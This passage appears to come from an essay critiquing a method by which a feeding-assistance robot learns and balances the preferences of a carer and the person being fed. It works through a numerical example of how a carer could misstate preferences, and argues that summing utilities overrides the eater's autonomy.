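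The method relies on people losing something when they lie. To make mixed control look worthless, the carer would have to refuse it when it was the only help available and feed the person by hand. If feeding by hand is worth 0 points to the carer, each refusal loses 5 points. Six refusals lose 30 points, but the lie then gains the carer 3 points per meal, which makes up the loss after ten meals. In this example, the method gives little protection against lying when a short demonstration is followed by years of service. The first paper also proposes that people share control of the system while it learns, so that it infers their preferences and balances their interests at the same time.

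Maximising the total is a questionable aim here even if everyone is honest, because it treats the carer's saved time and the other person's control over how they eat as the same kind of thing. If robot feeding were worth 12 to an overworked carer, the total for that option would be 15, and the robot would feed someone who wanted to hold the fork themselves. Letting the person eating decide how they are fed would prevent this, but the carer could lose the time the robot would have saved. The carer could then fairly ask for more help with the rest of the work, which changing the robot's settings can't provide.
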